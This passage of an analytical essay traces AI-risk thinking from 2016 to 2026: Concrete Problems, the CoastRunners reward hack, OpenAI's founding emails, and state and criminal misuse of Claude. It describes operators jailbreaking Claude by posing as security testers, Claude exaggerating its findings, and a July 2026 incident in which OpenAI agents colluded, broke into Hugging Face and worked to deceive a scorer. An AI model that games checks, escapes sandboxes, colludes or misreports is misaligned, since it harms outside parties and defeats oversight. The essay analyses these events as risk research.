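In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 replied, about a fifth of those they asked. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that machines able to do every task better than people would have an extremely bad long-run effect, such as human extinction. The figure from the 2008 Oxford conference was also 5%, though the questions differed. More importantly, the Oxford respondents were attending a meeting about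 catastrophes, while Grace and her colleagues chose people for their publications. Those interested in the subject may still have been more likely to reply. Takeover had become a common concern in the sense that many researchers thought a disaster possible, though most did not expect one.

### How *Concrete Problems* recast the worry

Researchers who wanted to work on the danger still needed problems they could test, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed some. The six researchers behind the paper worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They avoided arguing from superintelligence because they thought it led to speculative, imprecise discussions. They wrote instead about accidents, in which a system built for a task produces harmful results that its designers did not expect.

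They described five problems, using an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

| Problem | What goes wrong | The cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The goal leaves out other things people care about | Knocks over a vase because that is quicker |
| Reward hacking | The goal has an easy solution that nobody wanted | Disables its vision so that it sees no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Checking what people really want is too expensive to do often | Cannot ask about every object, so it may throw away a lost phone |
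| Safe exploration | Trying something new can do serious harm | Puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| Distributional shift | The surroundings differ from those in training | Uses its office methods on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

Several of these problems are small-scale versions of those in the older arguments. The robot that breaks a vase has the same fault as Bostrom's paperclip machine. Reward hacking includes wireheading, and the tank story is about conditions changing between training and use. Researchers could now study each problem without first deciding whether an intelligence explosion was likely.

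The list also showed that small versions of the problem were hard to solve. One way to prevent side effects is to penalise a robot for any change to its surroundings, but the robot would then also try to stop people from changing things. Designers could instead penalise only differences from what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing is not always harmless, for example when the robot is carrying a heavy box. A third idea is to limit the robot's influence. One existing measure of influence counts the outcomes an agent can choose between, so it gives very little weight to a button that cuts the power to a million homes, because the robot can only press it or not.

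Amodei and colleagues conceded that developers could often correct such faults in the simple systems of the time, but expected the faults to matter more as machines became more capable and acted with less supervision. They suggested, among other things, leaving a deliberate weakness in the reward system as a trip wire to expose any agent that exploited it. They noted that a sufficiently capable agent might recognize and avoid the trip wire, which is the problem Bostrom called the treacherous turn.

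The list in *Concrete Problems* leaves out misuse and races between states because it covers only harm that the designer did not want. The paper also sorts accidents by where the technical design went wrong. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the problems to real cases and looked for what such a framework does not adequately address.

### The boat race

The best-known example of reward hacking came six months later. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Amodei and Jack Clark described training a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Human players try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress. The researchers assumed a high score would mean a good race.

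The program found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets repeatedly, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats, went the wrong way and never finished, but its average score was 20% higher than that of human players.

Suppose, for illustration, that the course has 40 targets worth one point each and takes two minutes, while each lap of the lagoon takes six seconds and hits three targets. Circling the lagoon for two minutes then scores 60 points, compared with 40 for completing the course. DeepMind (2020) later explained the problem in general terms. Designers often give a program small rewards along the way because it would rarely reach the finish by chance, but these extra rewards can change which behaviour is best unless they have a special mathematical form.

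In the simplest case, every position has a value, such as how far along the course it is, and the reward for each move is the value of the new position minus the value of the old one. A boat that advances from 30 to 50 gains 20 points, and it loses them if it goes back to 30. A boat that circles back to where it started therefore gains nothing overall, and it can gain only by moving towards the finish. CoastRunners gave points for hitting targets and took none away for going back, so a boat could earn points forever by repeating the same circle.

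This is good evidence for one part of the argument about AI acting on its own. The program exploited a gap between the score and the purpose that competent researchers had missed, and it did so without malice or any understanding of racing. It had searched for whatever scored best, as Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to do with Hibbard's happy faces. But the example doesn't support the rest of the argument, because the program did not tamper with the score, hide anything or resist correction, and anyone could see what was wrong by watching the boat.

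Amodei thought the underlying problem was that machines were getting better at prediction and action faster than people were getting better at setting goals for them. In *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), he argued that this gap would be most dangerous if AGI came soon, through larger versions of existing methods, because people would have little practice in specifying complicated goals. His team at OpenAI was working with DeepMind researchers, including Legg, on one remedy. They showed people pairs of short video clips of a program's behaviour, asked which was better, and trained a second program to predict the answers. The first program then used these predictions as its reward.

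The method resembles Hibbard's 2004 design, in which people's agreement guided what the machine learned to value. It also had the weakness Yudkowsky had pointed out. In one experiment, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between an object and the camera instead of grasping the object, so the people judging it thought it had succeeded.

### OpenAI and the fear of a single owner

The founders of OpenAI also worried about machines with bad goals, but their plan began with the fear that one company would own the first AGI. On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, sent Elon Musk an email that Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces. Altman wrote that people almost certainly could not stop the development of AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He asked whether Y Combinator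 should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit.

Altman used Vinge's argument about competition as a reason to join in. In June he proposed to build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which he considered the safest kind of future because it spread power widely. Safety was to be a "first-class requirement". Although he wanted to spread power, he also suggested that five people, including himself and Musk, should govern the project and decide what was good for the world whenever this was unclear.

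OpenAI launched as a non-profit in December 2015, with Musk and Altman as co-chairs and Sutskever, from the Toronto team, as its leading scientist. Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that many AIs would probably be better than a few. Altman said anything the group developed would be available to everyone. When Levy asked whether this would help a villain, Altman answered that most people are good and that many AIs could stop the occasional bad actor. Hibbard had made a similar argument for open designs in 2008.

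Emails between OpenAI's founders show that they were preoccupied with DeepMind. In February 2016 Musk wrote that the company was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that a DeepMind win would be very bad news, because he believed it wanted one mind to rule the world. He urged his colleagues to pay whatever it took to hire the best people. In terms of the 2013 race model, OpenAI's founders had added another team to the race, with a good deal of enmity towards the leader, DeepMind.

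The two laboratories had thus started by ranking the dangers differently. DeepMind's founders thought that a careful group should build AGI under a board's supervision, and they tried to keep armies and their own parent company from misusing it. OpenAI's founders thought that no single group deserved that much trust, so they promised to give the technology away. Both groups acted partly out of fear, but they plainly also wanted to make the discovery themselves.

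### Scott Alexander's objection

Six days after the announcement, the blogger Scott Alexander argued in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) that OpenAI was guarding against the wrong danger. He imagined that rich and clever people in the 1920s foresaw the atomic bomb and feared that one country would monopolise it. To prevent this, they invented a bomb that anyone could build from car parts and posted the instructions to every household. No country could monopolise the bomb, but a builder who made a small mistake would blow up half the planet, and everyone died within a week.

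His reasoning about AI runs roughly as follows:

1. A careful team, led by "Dr. Good", will test its AI for as long as safety requires. A careless one, led by "Dr. Amoral", will not.
2. Testing takes time, so Dr. Amoral's careless team wins any fair race.
3. The careful team can win only if it has a large lead, which it might get by attracting the best researchers.
4. If it publishes what it learns, the careless team can copy the work, skip the tests and switch the machine on first.
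5. Openness therefore lets the most careless person in the world set the pace.

Alexander accepted that openness would help if AI progressed slowly and stayed easy to control, because it would keep anyone from gaining too much power by owning the only AI. But he thought it more likely that AI would go from below human ability to above it very quickly. In that case it would hardly matter who had a copy, because nobody would control it for long. He added that even a villain controlling the first superintelligence would be very good news, because that would be more control than people could reasonably expect.

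Suppose that openness lowers the chance of a lasting tyranny by 15 percentage points and raises the chance that an accident kills everyone by 5 points. Openness is then worthwhile only if the tyranny would be at least a third as bad as extinction. Alexander thought it would be far less bad than that. He wrote that he would prefer constitutional government to rule by Google, but that the two dangers did not belong on the same scale.

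Alexander was convincing about accidents, since his argument needs only one careless team. He was less convincing about tyranny. He expected governments to restrain any company that became too powerful, but a government could itself be the tyrant, and Hibbard had explained why a ruler with obedient machines would no longer need anyone's consent. Alexander also relied heavily on machines improving suddenly. If they improved over many years, others would have time to study a published design and find its faults before it became dangerous.

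### "Less open"

OpenAI's founders read the objection. On January 2, 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the court papers sent Musk a link to the essay, and Musk forwarded it to his colleagues. Sutskever replied within the hour. OpenAI (2024) quotes him as writing that "it will make sense to start being less open" as AI gets closer. He said the "Open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was fine not to share the science. Musk agreed, replying "Yup".

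Sutskever had largely accepted Alexander's argument, at least for a future in which machines improve suddenly and safe ones are harder to build. He also wrote in the email that openness was useful in the meantime because it helped with recruitment. Less than a month earlier, Altman had told the public that everything would be available to everyone. In July 2017, Amodei told Wiblin that people had misunderstood the name OpenAI, which referred to the benefits of AI and not to open-source software.

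This answer gives up the safeguard that Hibbard and Cascio had valued most, which was to let outsiders see the design so that they could check it and build their own. Outsiders who only receive the benefits depend on the continued goodwill of whoever controls the organisation.

### Avoiding an "AGI dictatorship"

The founders faced that question in 2017, when they realised how much computing power they would need. In July, Sutskever estimated that AGI would take less than $10 billion of hardware. OpenAI says the non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and somewhat more than $90 million from others. Ten billion dollars is roughly seventy times that total.

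National competition now entered the founders' plans too. On July 21, Musk forwarded a news report about China's aim to lead the world in AI by 2030, and warned that the Chinese would do "whatever it takes" to obtain OpenAI's work. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, replied with a three-step proposal, which OpenAI (2024) later published. OpenAI would stay a non-profit until the end of the year, then become a company that also made hardware, and at some unknown date become a "government project". This would move it away from the plan to share AI with the world and closer to the real Manhattan Project.

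Musk wanted to own most of the new company and be its chief executive. He told the others that he would have control at first but this would change quickly as the board grew. On September 20, Sutskever and Brockman wrote that they no longer believed this. They said OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship" and reminded Musk that he feared Hassabis might create one. They argued that it therefore made no sense to set up a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. They also told Altman that they did not understand why he wanted to be chief executive so much.

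Musk ended the talks within minutes. He left the board in February 2018, and OpenAI created a for-profit arm the next year. He later sued, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying the original mission, and Altman accused him of trying to help his own AI company. In May 2026, a jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it never decided whether they had betrayed the mission (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk*, 2026).

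The emails are better evidence than later memories, because the founders wrote them at the time and did not expect to publish them. But two hostile sides in a lawsuit selected them. The founders' promise to use AGI for everyone did not settle who would carry it out, and the emails do show that the founders, who had started a rival to DeepMind because they feared a dictator, soon had the same fear about one another.

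### Amodei's view in 2017

Amodei joined OpenAI in the summer of 2016, and in an interview with Wiblin published in July 2017, he put several of the worries in order. He preferred to talk about AGI rather than superintelligence because nobody knew whether machines would quickly surpass the human level.

He began with accidents. A self-driving car that is safe 99.9% of the time is not safe enough for the road, he pointed out, and an AGI would act in a far wider range of situations. An AGI that ran the stock market badly could do a lot of harm before anyone could undo it. At the extreme, he saw no reason in principle why an AGI could not destroy humanity, as Bostrom feared. But he disagreed with people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) who considered this the likely or default outcome. He thought there might be a better than even chance that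 the way to make AGI safe would become clear as it got closer.

He still wanted to prepare, and compared safety research to a fire alarm, which is worth installing even if the smoke usually comes from a barbecue. The comparison fits a danger that gives some warning, but if Bostrom was right about the treacherous turn, the most serious danger might give none.

Amodei's other worry was misuse. Even if researchers made an AGI safe, he said, a disturbed individual, an organisation or a state might deliberately use it to do harm. Solving the first danger might make this one worse, since an obedient machine is also useful to a bad owner. He did not list a race between countries as a separate danger, but part of his job was to get AI organisations to cooperate. OpenAI and DeepMind were sharing safety research so that neither would rush out an unsafe system.

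He worked almost entirely on preventing accidents, which he could study with small experiments. OpenAI had about 55 employees at the time. Its safety team was Amodei and Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, and they expected a third member within weeks.

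## 2017 to 2026: what has happened with each of the three worries

Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and started Anthropic with several colleagues in 2021. By then both companies were building large language models, which are neural networks trained first to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text and then to follow instructions. OpenAI's ChatGPT brought them to the general public in November 2022. By 2025 companies were also selling them as agents, which carry out long tasks by running programs and using the internet with little supervision. An agent can do some of the work of a hacker, an engineer or a laboratory assistant, so people could at last compare the worries of the 2000s with events.

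### An espionage campaign that used Claude

In September 2025 Anthropic found that someone was using its model, Claude, to break into organisations' computers. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributed the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful.

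Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved a few important decisions, such as when to begin an attack and which data to take. Claude's training discourages it from helping with crimes, so the operators pretended to work for security companies that were testing defences. They also divided the work into small tasks that each looked legitimate.

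In one sequence that Anthropic described, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. If each intrusion takes four hours of Claude's time and ten minutes of the operator's, one operator can in principle supervise 24 at once. Joy had worried about how many people could do great harm, but that number might stay the same while each person makes many more attempts. Twenty-four independent attempts by one person carry the same total risk as one attempt each by 24 people.

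Claude often exaggerated what it had found. It sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

All this comes from Anthropic, whose product the spies used. Its account of the campaign included no technical traces that other defenders could check, and the company had an interest in concluding that the same abilities made Claude crucial for defence. Its later reports are easier to check. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) lists such traces for several operations, and Microsoft had independently described the methods used in one of those operations in July.

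### How quickly the evidence on cyberattacks changed

The broadest assessment of the evidence is the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after a 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Bengio, Clare and colleagues published its second edition in February 2026, with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. They found growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in real cyberattacks. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, underground markets were selling ready-made AI tools that reduced the skill an attacker needed, and an AI agent had placed in the top 5% of teams in a major cybersecurity competition.

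Bengio and colleagues still thought fully autonomous attacks were limited. TechInformed's *AI still can’t run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* quotes their explanation that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks. Agents lost track of what they were doing and failed to recover from simple errors. This was a fair reading of the research available to them, but it was out of date within six months. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked another company for days without anyone telling them to.

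Deliberate attackers had also automated more of their work. Anthropic's September report covers operations that it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, which Anthropic linked to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and was especially interested in drones. Its AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malicious software and, if so, rewrote the software until they couldn't. Spies used to need a person to build a new tool each time defenders learned to recognise the old one, but replacing a tool now takes much less work.

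### Lone individuals, gangs and states

Joy feared misuse by individuals and small groups, and some recorded cases fit that fear. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* described a criminal with only basic coding skills who made ransomware with AI and sold it to others. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In spring 2026, a single French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks, and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The activist ran the month-long campaign using AI access stolen from paying customers.

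Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that the most dangerous users stood out by how well they organised the AI's work, and no longer by their technical skill. Joy had expected something like this when he predicted that knowledge would spread until the barrier to entry disappeared.

Organised groups still feature in most of the serious cases. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective, stole data from companies and demanded money not to publish it. One affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Operators in the Chinese city of Changsha targeted roughly fifty organisations and gathered material that matched the interests of state intelligence. Two of them were undergraduates, and one was applying for a job at a security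 company. It is hard to say whether students like these count as individuals, a gang or part of a state's supply of hackers.

Governments have also used AI against the people they rule, which worried Hibbard more than Joy. Anthropic reported surveillance systems built to identify and monitor dissidents, and listed state propaganda institutions among the users it had banned.

These cases don't show which group does the most harm overall, because Anthropic chose the most notable ones and said they were not typical. It can also see only its own users, so its records leave out criminals who run downloaded models on their own computers. Ordinary fraud by unknown individuals may do more total damage than all the famous campaigns. The cases do show that AI has greatly increased what one person can do with a computer, but none involved anything like the mass deaths that Joy, Rees and Kurzweil feared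 from a single attacker.

### Biology and weapons

The evidence on biological weapons is mostly about what models might make possible. Bengio and colleagues reported that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with such weapons. But Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes that they thought it very uncertain how much this increased the real-world danger, where making a weapon involves many practical difficulties. Aum Shinrikyo ran into those difficulties even though it had trained scientists and its own laboratories.

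The five biological cases that Anthropic published in September 2026 all involved working scientists rather than novices like the one in those tests. Most of the scientists were in state-supported research. One group wanted help with a proposal to make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Another researcher was planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Such work can lead to vaccines or to weapons, and Anthropic did not claim that anyone intended harm. It noted that thousands of scientists in the Soviet Union's secret programme had believed their research was basic or defensive.

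Anthropic's safeguards blocked the bird flu researcher from its better Claude models, so the researcher used weaker ones, mostly for clerical help and planning. In another case, a customer of an unauthorised reseller used a newer model to draft, in about an hour, an entire grant application on a family of viruses that includes smallpox. A search of 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

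Banning these users had a limited effect. The people behind one reselling service were back within days, and they changed the service to send any question Claude would refuse to a more permissive model. Suppose five companies each block 90% of dangerous requests and their mistakes are independent. Someone who can try all five has about a 41% chance of getting an answer from at least one. The most permissive company therefore largely determines how safe everyone is. Yudkowsky had seen this weakness in any strategy that needs everyone to cooperate.

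The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026) quotes Andrew Weber, a former US defence official, who wanted only trusted researchers to have access to models with this level of biological ability. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion. The idea is fairly close to what Kurzweil and Joy proposed in 2005 for the sequence of the 1918 flu virus, and it has the same weakness. Somebody has to decide whom to trust, and the scientists in these cases did work at real institutions.

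Anthropic also found six groups using Claude for conventional weapons programmes or for the intelligence and buying that support them. A cell in northern Yemen used it in place of software engineers while developing guided rockets. The cell already had the hardware and expertise, but a test flight apparently still failed. Joy expected knowledge alone to become enough for mass destruction. The Yemeni case suggests that AI can supply some of the missing knowledge, but that a weapon still has to work when it is physically tested.

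### From China's 2017 plan to the chip controls

In July 2017 China's government published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, the subject of the news report that had alarmed Musk. Under the plan, China was to keep pace with the world's leaders by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth a trillion yuan, or about $150 billion at the time. The plan covered medicine, cities and national defence, and also called for laws and ethical standards. By contrast, China's science plan of 2006 had no major project for AI.

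The United States responded mainly by trying to limit China's access to computing power. On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines needed to make them. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, produced slightly weaker versions that the rules allowed. A year later the government restricted those too.

The policy has since become less strict. In 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, another chip Nvidia had designed for China, then allowed them in return for a share of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider applications to sell the much more powerful H200, while still barring sales of Nvidia's newest chips. The government was now treating chips both as a military secret and as something to sell, which made it hard for a rival to tell how hostile it meant to be.

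Shulman and Armstrong thought AI would give inspectors little to find, and Yudkowsky expected laptops to be enough. None of them foresaw how much chips would matter. The most capable models need enormous data centres full of chips that only a few factories can make, which gives governments something physical to control.

A government that takes this approach mostly just delays its rivals. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by two-thirds every year, a developer with a third of the leader's chips can match the leader's result a year later. The value of the delay depends on how the leader uses that year.

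### Open models and copied ones

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a small Chinese company, released R1, a model that reasoned step by step before answering. OpenAI had shown its first model of this type only four months earlier. DeepSeek trained R1's underlying model on chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the original export controls. Investors were so surprised that Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day.

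DeepSeek also published R1's weights, the numbers that a neural network learns in training. Anyone with suitable computers could download the model, change it and run it without the company's permission. Alibaba, Moonshot and other Chinese companies did the same with their models, and during 2025 Chinese developers overtook American ones in downloads of new open models from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Hibbard and Cascio had hoped that open designs would prevent a few people from monopolising AI. Chinese companies have done more than OpenAI to realise that hope, though partly for commercial reasons, since a free model helps a latecomer win users. Publishing the weights also means that the developer cannot recall the model or ban a criminal who has a copy.

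Copying may explain some of the catching up. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), Anthropic named Moonshot and DeepSeek among the Chinese laboratories it accused of copying its models. The usual method, distillation, trains one model on the answers of another. Shulman and Armstrong had worried about stolen software, but a rival can distill a model without stealing its software, by asking it enough questions.

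### How Gubrud's forecast has held up

Gubrud expected a race to begin once the goal seemed about five years away. His timing looks roughly right, at least for the companies. In January 2026 Amodei thought AI that surpassed Nobel Prize winners in most fields could be one or two years away, though he said it might take much longer. Gubrud also doubted that any lead would last, and DeepSeek's four months support him. But a leader whose machines speed up its own research could still pull away one day.

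Gubrud was less accurate about who would compete. He wrote about states with secret arsenals, but private companies built the leading systems and sold access to almost anyone. One result is that countries now arm themselves with their rivals' commercial products. Anthropic found that a researcher with links to China's military had used Claude to write software for jamming radars and suppressing air defences. Halfway through the work, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. A Russian freelance team used Claude to develop a swarm of attack drones that could select targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. Gubrud had predicted that machines would take over military planning and design, but probably not that an American company would sell America's rivals access to them.

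Some of the danger he described has not appeared. No automated industry doubles every few months, and nuclear weapons still deter the great powers. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement shows that rivals can agree on a limit, though it was a small step because neither country had proposed letting AI decide.

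Cooperation continues among experts as well. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) had one leader in Beijing and another at Cambridge, and its contributors included people from Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and European safety organisations. They called for countries to coordinate safety tests, report incidents to one another and check that developers keep their promises. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries they examined had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. They left military AI out of the study, so this cooperation does not cover the area where Gubrud most wanted inspections.

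### Is it a race, and should anyone try to win it?

American officials openly treat AI as a competition between nations. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI, and the Trump administration called its July 2025 strategy *Winning the Race*. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made the fullest case for competing in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He argued that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, so the democracies had to get it first, and that a comfortable lead would also give them time to make it safe.

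Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge leader of the World Internet Conference study, argued in a 2025 paper that the race to superintelligence between the two countries was a dangerous fiction, because there was little evidence that China's government was pursuing superintelligence. China's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 fits his view, since it is mostly about getting AI into factories, services and government. But the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba have both said they are aiming for AGI or beyond, and a government that wants to lead the world in AI is unlikely to stop them.

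A third group accepts that states compete but thinks trying to win would be reckless. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that a state close to a monopoly on superintelligence would provoke its rivals into sabotaging the project. They hoped this threat would deter everyone, as nuclear retaliation does. De Garis had imagined the same fear leading to a world war. Sabotage of a data centre is more plausible, but deterrence works only if each side can tell how close the other is to superintelligence, which is very hard when the decisive progress is in software.

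The disagreement about China's intentions matters less than it seems, because one side's belief that it is in a race is enough to start one. Feigenbaum's alarm about Japan had led the United States to start large programmes against a rival that was hardly racing. A longer lead also does not guarantee more caution. In the 2013 race model, a policy that doubled both the lead and the hostility between the competitors would leave everyone exactly as unsafe as before.

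Competition between companies is easier to observe. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated plans for managing the most serious risks in 2025, and noted that most such measures were still voluntary. So companies have not abandoned precautions altogether, contrary to a crude reading of the model. But the plans are poor evidence of how much time a company will give up for safety when a competitor is about to release a better AI model.

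### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its agents could hack by giving tens of thousands of them practice problems, each in what was meant to be an isolated environment. By mistake, many of the problems were impossible to solve as instructed. Over the next few days, agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, whose only connection to the test was that it held data about it.

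OpenAI first reported that the agents had wanted to steal solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI then let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reached a different conclusion about the motive in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

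They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Within hours the agents had found a way to produce the correct answer to every problem, but they believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained it and fail them for cheating. They therefore worked together on ways to mislead the scorer, and broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not switched on any check for cheating.

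The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task and unethical. Most joined anyway because they expected it to help the group, although at least one judged it malicious and refused. Some agents sabotaged their own chances so that others could learn from the result. About 7% of the records the investigators examined contained falsified entries, all small and apparently tests. Greenblatt (2026) added in a short summary that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people; they usually targeted the scorer.

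The investigation had serious limits. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove confidential information. The investigators spent six days at the company, had no access to the model that had done most of the work, and relied on other AI agents to read records too long for people. In the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one reader objected that nobody should call it independent when access to future incidents depended on OpenAI's goodwill. That dependence is a good reason to suspect that the full story is worse, but little reason to doubt the main findings, since they reflect badly on OpenAI.

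According to The Decoder, METR had documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, and Anthropic had reported agents that escaped from their test environments to cheat.

### Which of the old predictions fit

The incident resembles predictions from the 2000s in several respects. The agents were trying to get a pass mark, not to harm Hugging Face or rebel, and another company's security was in the way. They collected access and passwords because both were useful for almost any plan, much as Omohundro had predicted for a machine whose only goal was to play chess. They also attacked the scorer instead of solving the problems, like the cleaning robot that rewires its sensor.

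This evidence also helps to settle Yudkowsky's dispute with Hibbard over the smiley faces. These agents could see what people wanted and described their own behaviour as out of bounds, but they continued. Yudkowsky had pointed to this same gap between understanding and motivation.

Other features would have surprised him. He and Bostrom usually pictured a single machine that improved itself and outwitted everyone. This case involved many similar agents, none far above human ability, which divided up the work and sometimes quarrelled over it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had worried that a confined AI would talk a guard into releasing it, but these agents escaped through shared software instead.

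The self-sacrifice is the hardest part to reconcile with Omohundro's drive for self-protection. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance left of passing its own test, and an experiment would ruin that chance but raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. On average, the group would gain three passes and lose 0.01. Running the experiment makes sense only for an agent that cares about the others' results as well as its own, and nobody had asked these agents to care about the others. Companies deliberately train their models to be helpful, and that helpfulness may have turned into loyalty to other agents.

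There was no intelligence explosion, and the agents did not attempt a treacherous turn in Bostrom's sense. They planned openly in writing that people could read. But Bengio and colleagues had found that it was becoming more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which is one condition for a treacherous turn.

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra wrote that the incident felt to her "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", compared with the cheating of six months before. She thought agents might soon be able to maintain a hidden presence inside an AI company, recruit later and more capable models, and gradually gain control of the company's work. A commenter suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and found that hiding things helped.

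Both could be right. The simpler explanation describes the motive, and the argument in the 2000s was that such a motive would be dangerous in a sufficiently capable machine. Cotra's percentage is harder to assess because nobody knows how much distance remains. The agents in July were pursuing a goal that ended with the test. A takeover would need agents whose aims outlast any single task, and the investigation found no agents like that.

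The test conditions also explain much of what happened. OpenAI had told the agents to hack, then given many of them problems they could not solve honestly. Such an agent has nothing to lose by cheating unless somebody penalises it. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how often agents misbehave in ordinary work. It is less reassuring about how they behave when somebody makes a mistake, which people will keep doing.

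### Amodei's list of 2026

Six months before the attack, Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, set out the dangers as he then saw them. He asked readers to imagine that a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to act ten times as fast as everyone else, suddenly appeared in about 2027. A national security adviser would have five things to worry about:

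| Amodei's risk | Closest worry of the 2000s | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| The country has hostile or alien aims of its own | AI acting on its own | Harm can come from a strange or unstable personality as well as from a goal |
| Terrorists and others use it to destroy | Misuse, as Joy described it | AI supplies the skill that the attacker lacks |
| A dictator or company uses it to seize power | Misuse by a ruling few, as Hibbard described it | An AI company is itself a suspect |
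| It takes part peacefully in the economy but causes mass unemployment or concentrates wealth | None of the three | Nobody has to misuse anything, and the machines can work perfectly |
| It changes the world so fast that society becomes unstable | None of the three | The harm comes from too much success |

Amodei's list does not treat national competition as a separate risk, but includes it under the fear that one power will use AI to dominate the others. The list therefore focuses more on the outcome of a race than on the competitors' haste, which is notable because Amodei heads a company in the race.

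Hibbard and a respondent at AGI-09 had already expected machines to take over people's jobs. But few of the early writers treated economic disruption as a danger in its own right, probably because they expected an intelligence explosion to make the question of jobs short-lived. If AI improves over years instead, people may lose their jobs long before any machine could threaten their lives. The World Internet Conference study found that harm from misuse was already widespread, while effects on employment and education were building up gradually.

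Amodei disagreed with both extreme views about AI acting on its own. Some people think it cannot happen because companies train models to obey. He answered that models had already shown deception, blackmail and cheating, and that training a model was more like growing something than building it. Others think powerful AI will inevitably seek power because power helps with almost any goal. He said this argument went back at least 20 years and thought its supporters mistook a vague idea about incentives for a proof.

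His main objection was that it assumes a machine with a single narrow goal. Language models pick up many humanlike motives and characters from the enormous amount of human writing they learn from. Later training mostly selects among these and can also teach a model how to go about a task, so the model doesn't have to work out for itself that power is useful. It might still go wrong in odd ways, such as copying the rebellious machines in science fiction or taking a moral idea to a monstrous conclusion.

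The Hugging Face agents fit this picture quite well. They reacted with excitement when they found one another, appealed to one another's honour and gave things up for the group. A pure maximiser of test scores would be unlikely to do any of this. Yet these humanlike motives did not make the agents safe, as they still converged on gathering access and deceiving the scorer. Amodei was probably right that the old theory is too simple, but the incident suggests that its conclusions can be correct even when its assumptions are wrong.

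### AI as normal technology

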